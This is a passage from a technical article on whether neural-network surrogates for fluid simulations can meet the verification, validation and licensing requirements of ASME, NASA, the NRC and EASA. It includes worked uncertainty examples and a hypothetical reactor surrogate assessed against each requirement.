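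When trained on 50 simulations, the network correctly showed where the cabin would be hot or cold. The researchers suggested that engineers could use it to discard bad designs and then run the solver on the rest. When it was trained on 500, they judged its predicted temperatures accurate enough for engineers to skip CFD in early design and use it only in the detailed stage. On an image-similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the network scored 0.995 with 500 simulations, compared with 0.943 for a linear model.

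At 45 minutes per simulation, the full set took about 1,620 hours. Running 50 simulations and training the network took 38 hours, a time saving of 98%. With 500 simulations, it took 376 hours, a saving of 77%. These figures leave out the 80 simulations used to choose between versions of the network. Including them reduces the savings to about 94% and 73%.

The recommendations go beyond what the tests support. The cabin's shape never changed, so the "designs" were different operating conditions, and Zhang and colleagues drew the 80 test cases at random from the same set of combinations as the training data. They did not check whether screening with the network trained on 50 simulations would have discarded the right designs. An engineer would need to know the largest temperature error in degrees before relying on the network trained on 500, and image similarity doesn't measure that.

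## What standards and regulators require of safety simulations

A wrong temperature prediction in a reactor safety analysis could contribute to damaged fuel. Engineers who use a simulation in safety work therefore have to show that the program solves its equations correctly, that the mesh is fine enough and that the results agree with experiments. They also have to estimate the remaining error and state the conditions under which that estimate holds.

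### How a solver earns trust

Engineers start by running the solver on problems with known exact solutions. Real flows have no known exact solution, so engineers estimate the error due to the mesh by repeating the calculation on finer meshes. Suppose a drag coefficient comes out as 0.320, 0.304 and 0.300 on three meshes, each with cells half as wide as the last. The first refinement changed the answer by 0.016 and the second by 0.004, a quarter as much. If each further refinement changes it by a quarter as much as the one before, the remaining changes will add up to about 0.0013, so the finest result is about 0.4% from the exact solution of the equations.

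Validation then tests whether those equations describe the real flow. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a method for this. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), which ASME reaffirmed in 2021, is still the current edition. The engineer subtracts the measured value $D$ from the simulated value $S$ to get the difference $E$, and calculates its uncertainty as

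$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2}.$$

The three terms are the uncertainties due to the numerical method, the inputs and the measurement. The model's own error probably lies between $E - u_{\text{val}}$ and $E + u_{\text{val}}$. For example, if the simulation gives 612 °C, the experiment gives 600 °C and the three uncertainties are 3, 4 and 5 °C, then $u_{\text{val}}$ is about 7 °C, and the model probably overestimates the temperature by 5 to 19 °C.

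This result holds for one quantity under one set of conditions, which ASME calls a validation point. Estimating the solver's accuracy between and beyond such points still requires engineering judgement.

How much evidence a simulation needs depends on its use. ASME (2026) lists a separate standard for medical devices, VVUQ 40, which requires more credibility the more a decision relies on the model and the more serious a wrong decision would be. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the shuttle Columbia, applies the same idea to models of every kind. It has one five-point scale for the consequences of a wrong decision and another for the model's influence on that decision. If an error could kill someone, the model should meet the whole standard even when tests supply as much of the evidence as the simulation does. If the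 worst outcome is an injury that needs first aid, managers can decide how much of the standard to apply.

NASA also grades eleven factors, including the origin of the data, validation and uncertainty, from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A model must meet all of a grade's conditions to receive that grade. NASA advises against combining the grades, so a thorough review can't make up for missing validation.

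### How the nuclear regulator reviews accident models

Binding US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require reactor applicants to analyse possible accidents. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the cladding (the metal tube around the fuel) may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

Two guidance documents from December 2005 describe how to build and review the models for these analyses. Regulatory Guide 1.203 is for developers, according to the official notice, NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006). NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) is for the agency's own reviewers, who look for the following:

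1. **A ranking of the physics.** The applicant describes the accident and ranks each physical process by its effect on the results that matter for safety, such as peak cladding temperature.
2. **Complete documentation.** A qualified engineer must be able to understand the model without asking its developers. The documents state the equations, the approximations and the limits of each part.
3. **A frozen version.** The applicant runs all the tests with the version under review, because even a small change can affect results that seem unrelated to it.
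4. **Separate tests.** Experiments on individual processes show how accurately the code models each one.
5. **Integral tests.** Experiments on whole systems show whether the code predicts how the processes interact. The test facilities are usually smaller than a reactor, so the applicant also has to analyse the effects of scale.
6. **Full coverage.** The tests span all the conditions that occur in the accident. They compare every important measured variable, so that two errors can't cancel and make one result look right.
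7. **Enough margin.** The combined uncertainty of the code and its application must be smaller than the safety margin.

For example, suppose a code predicts a peak cladding temperature of 1,100 °C, which is 104 °C below the limit. If the solver's uncertainty is 80 °C, the analysis passes. If a surrogate replaced the solver and added an independent uncertainty of 50 °C, the total would be $\sqrt{80^2+50^2}$, or 94 °C, and the analysis would still pass. If the surrogate added 80 °C instead, the total would be 113 °C and the analysis would fail.

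For loss-of-coolant accidents, applicants can instead use a deliberately pessimistic method, which needs no uncertainty analysis. But they must show that the results are pessimistic, which would be hard with a network that can err in either direction.

### What regulators have published on machine learning

The requirement most relevant to surrogates is binding and covers all analytical codes. In March 2026, the NRC unveiled Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, including molten-salt and gas-cooled designs. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes it as the first new licensing framework since 1989. Part 53 requires codes that model the behaviour of plant systems to be "qualified for the range of conditions for which they are to be used" (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). A neural surrogate used for this purpose would presumably have to meet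 the same requirement.

The most specific guidance is in a handbook that NASA (2026) published to accompany its standard. It applies the same credibility and risk assessments to machine-learning surrogates as to other models when they support critical decisions. It also recommends evidence about the training data:

- There should be enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence that the application needs.
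- The data should include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- Developers should look for coincidental patterns that the network may have learned.
- They should check that the data are not so clean that the network fails on noisy real inputs.

The first recommendation is hard to meet for a network with millions of parameters, and the handbook gives no formula for how much data is enough.

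The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. In this guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to test it on data independent of the training data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. Both documents mainly concern AI used in aviation products and services, rather than design tools that supply evidence for a certificate.

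Nuclear regulators have so far concentrated on whether their existing rules are suitable. In June 2023, the NRC began a review of whether its regulations and guidance were flexible enough for AI. An NRC official told Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that the regulations were fairly flexible, but that verifying whether an AI system is explainable was more difficult. The agency was then considering a single regulatory guide on AI. (Since an executive order of September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, according to NRC's *Super Intelligence*.)

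In 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts also published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper that offers principles but creates no new requirements. In April 2026, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project reported on using AI to monitor nuclear plants in real time. Its participants worked through a mock safety case (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026).

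| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NRC accident-analysis rules (Part 50) | In force | Binding |
| NRC Part 53 | 2026 | Binding on applicants who use it |
| NRC guide and review plan for accident models | 2005 | Guidance |
| NASA standard | 2024 | Binding only where a NASA directive or contract requires it |
| NASA handbook | 2026 | Guidance |
| ASME standard for CFD | 2009, reaffirmed 2021 | Voluntary |
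| ASME standard for medical devices | 2018 | Voluntary |
| EASA concept paper | 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA regulatory proposal | 2025 | Draft for consultation |
| Joint paper by three nuclear regulators | 2024 | Principles |

The nuclear rules may change soon. In July 2026, the NRC's independent reactor safety advisory committee reviewed one part of a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations (ACRS, 2026). That part would adjust requirements to the different risks of large reactors, small reactors and microreactors.

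### One surrogate against the requirements

A hypothetical surrogate predicts the coolant flow in a reactor after a pump failure. Its developers trained it on the first 80% of one simulation and tested it on the rest, where its average error was 2%. They want it to predict peak cladding temperature for pump failures at other power levels and flow rates. The solver that produced the data is already well validated for these accidents.

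| Requirement | Does the surrogate meet it? | Evidence that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with a known origin (NASA) | Yes, if the developers recorded the solver version, mesh and settings | None needed |
| A frozen version (NRC) | Yes, until someone retrains it | A repeat of the tests after each retraining |
| Correct implementation (NASA) | Partly, because software tests can't show that the network solves the flow equations | Errors relative to the solver in many cases, plus checks of mass, momentum and energy |
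| Abnormal conditions in the training data (NASA) | No, since the data cover one event | Simulations of other failures, powers and flow rates |
| Agreement with a credible reference across the range of use (NASA) | No, only for one accident | Separate test simulations spread across the range |
| Separate and integral tests (NRC) | No | Comparisons with experiments on each important process and on whole systems |
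| Uncertainty smaller than the margin (NRC) | No, because its error in other accidents is unknown | Errors from independent simulations, combined with the solver's uncertainty |
| Qualification for the range of use (eCFR) | No | All the evidence above, plus a check that rejects inputs outside the tested range |

The surrogate might still earn a 2 out of 4 for validation on NASA's scale. NASA lets developers validate a surrogate against a more detailed model instead of an experiment, but the surrogate can't receive a higher grade than that model. Grade 2 requires validation points inside the system's operating range and good agreement for at least some important results. The one simulated accident could be enough if the test included such a result. Grade 3 requires points that cover a significant part of the range and good agreement for all important results, which one accident can't provide.

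Even for the accident used in training, the test may provide no evidence that the surrogate correctly predicts the result that matters, the peak cladding temperature. If the peak occurs in the first 80% of the simulation, the test on the last 20% doesn't include it.

The error at the cladding surface could also be larger than the 2% average. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Anisotropic Boundary Correction for Aerodynamic Simulation*, describe a similar problem in aerodynamics. The region next to a wing or car body is a small part of the flow, but errors there affect the predicted lift and drag. The researchers added a correction based on the directions along and perpendicular to the surface, which reduced the error near the surface by about 38% on average. An accident analysis would need a separate measure of the error in cladding temperature.

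More simulations would close several of the gaps, but they would not supply the missing comparisons with experiments. If the developers drew test accidents at random from the intended range, 59 independent cases without a failure would bring the upper bound on the failure rate just below 5%.

Retraining is another difficulty. Lee and colleagues note that such models must be retrained for conditions outside their training range, but each retraining changes the network's parameters, so it no longer matches the frozen version. A surrogate that learns continuously from plant data would need either repeated assessment or advance approval of the updating procedure.

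### Whether validation carries over from the solver

According to NASA's handbook, a surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limitations of its parent model and adds some of its own. This contradicts an argument developers might make, that a surrogate can skip most of this testing because it reproduces a solver that has already passed it.

The NRC's review plan helps explain why the solver's credibility does not transfer as easily. It distinguishes two kinds of equation in an accident code. Field equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and hold wherever their basic assumptions do. Closure relationships supply the missing quantities, such as the heat flow from a hot surface into water, and are often approximations valid over a much narrower range.

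A solver applied to new conditions still enforces the field equations, although its closure relationships may become inaccurate. A surrogate trained only on solver output does not enforce those equations. In effect, the whole network is a closure relationship, and there is little reason to trust it outside the conditions in which it has been tested.

Approved codes already contain formulas fitted to data, which supports the case for surrogates. Some of these formulas are not very accurate, and Furlong and colleagues tested a neural network that predicted critical heat flux better than two established ones. Regulators accept such formulas when applicants have measured the formulas' errors and stated their limits, and a network could qualify in the same way.

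This argument works best for a network that replaces one formula. The critical heat flux network had only a few inputs and a large set of measurements. A surrogate for a whole flow may take thousands or millions of numbers as input, so no set of experiments can cover every combination. Replacing one formula may also need less review. If an applicant changes an approved code, NRC reviewers can limit their review to the new material, as long as nothing in it invalidates the earlier approval. Replacing the entire solver would leave little of the original approval to rely on.

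Many uses of surrogates don't need this much evidence. A surrogate that ranks early design ideas has little effect on safety if later tests will expose its mistakes. Both VVUQ 40 and NASA's standard would require less evidence for it than for one used as the only basis for a safety decision.

### Screening with a surrogate and confirming with a solver

Engineers can also use a surrogate to search many cases and then run the solver for the final calculation. The Siemens team that modelled car cabins recommended this approach, and the faster version of the aerofoil hybrid used it.

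In screening, the dangerous mistake is to dismiss a case that would be unsafe according to the solver. Suppose again that the temperature limit is 1,204 °C and the solver's uncertainty is 80 °C, so engineers want to examine any case in which the solver would predict more than 1,124 °C. If the surrogate can underestimate the solver's result by up to 60 °C, they have to run the solver on every case for which the surrogate predicts more than 1,064 °C. They can then check the screening by running the solver on a random sample of the dismissed cases. If 300 checks found no unsafe case, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe cases among those dismissed would be about 1%.

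Even if the solver confirms a surrogate's results, some requirements on the surrogate remain. On NASA's scale, credible results from a second model reduce the first model's influence only from 5 to 4 when there are no data from the real system or a similar one. With that reduction, managers can decide whether the surrogate has to meet the full standard if an error could cause a minor injury, but it should still meet the full standard if an error could cause severe injury or death. The surrogate's influence is arguably lower if the decision depends only on the solver's results, but engineers still need evidence that screening with the surrogate doesn't miss dangerous cases.

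There seems to be no public case of a regulator accepting a neural flow surrogate as the main evidence for certifying an aircraft or licensing a reactor. Aircraft certification may be the easier place to introduce them. According to NASA's handbook, commercial aviation can reduce the risk from modelling errors through many hours of flight tests, whereas space missions often use one-of-a-kind systems with few chances to test them in operation. Reactor designers have even less opportunity to test a severe accident at full scale, so they depend more on accurate simulations.
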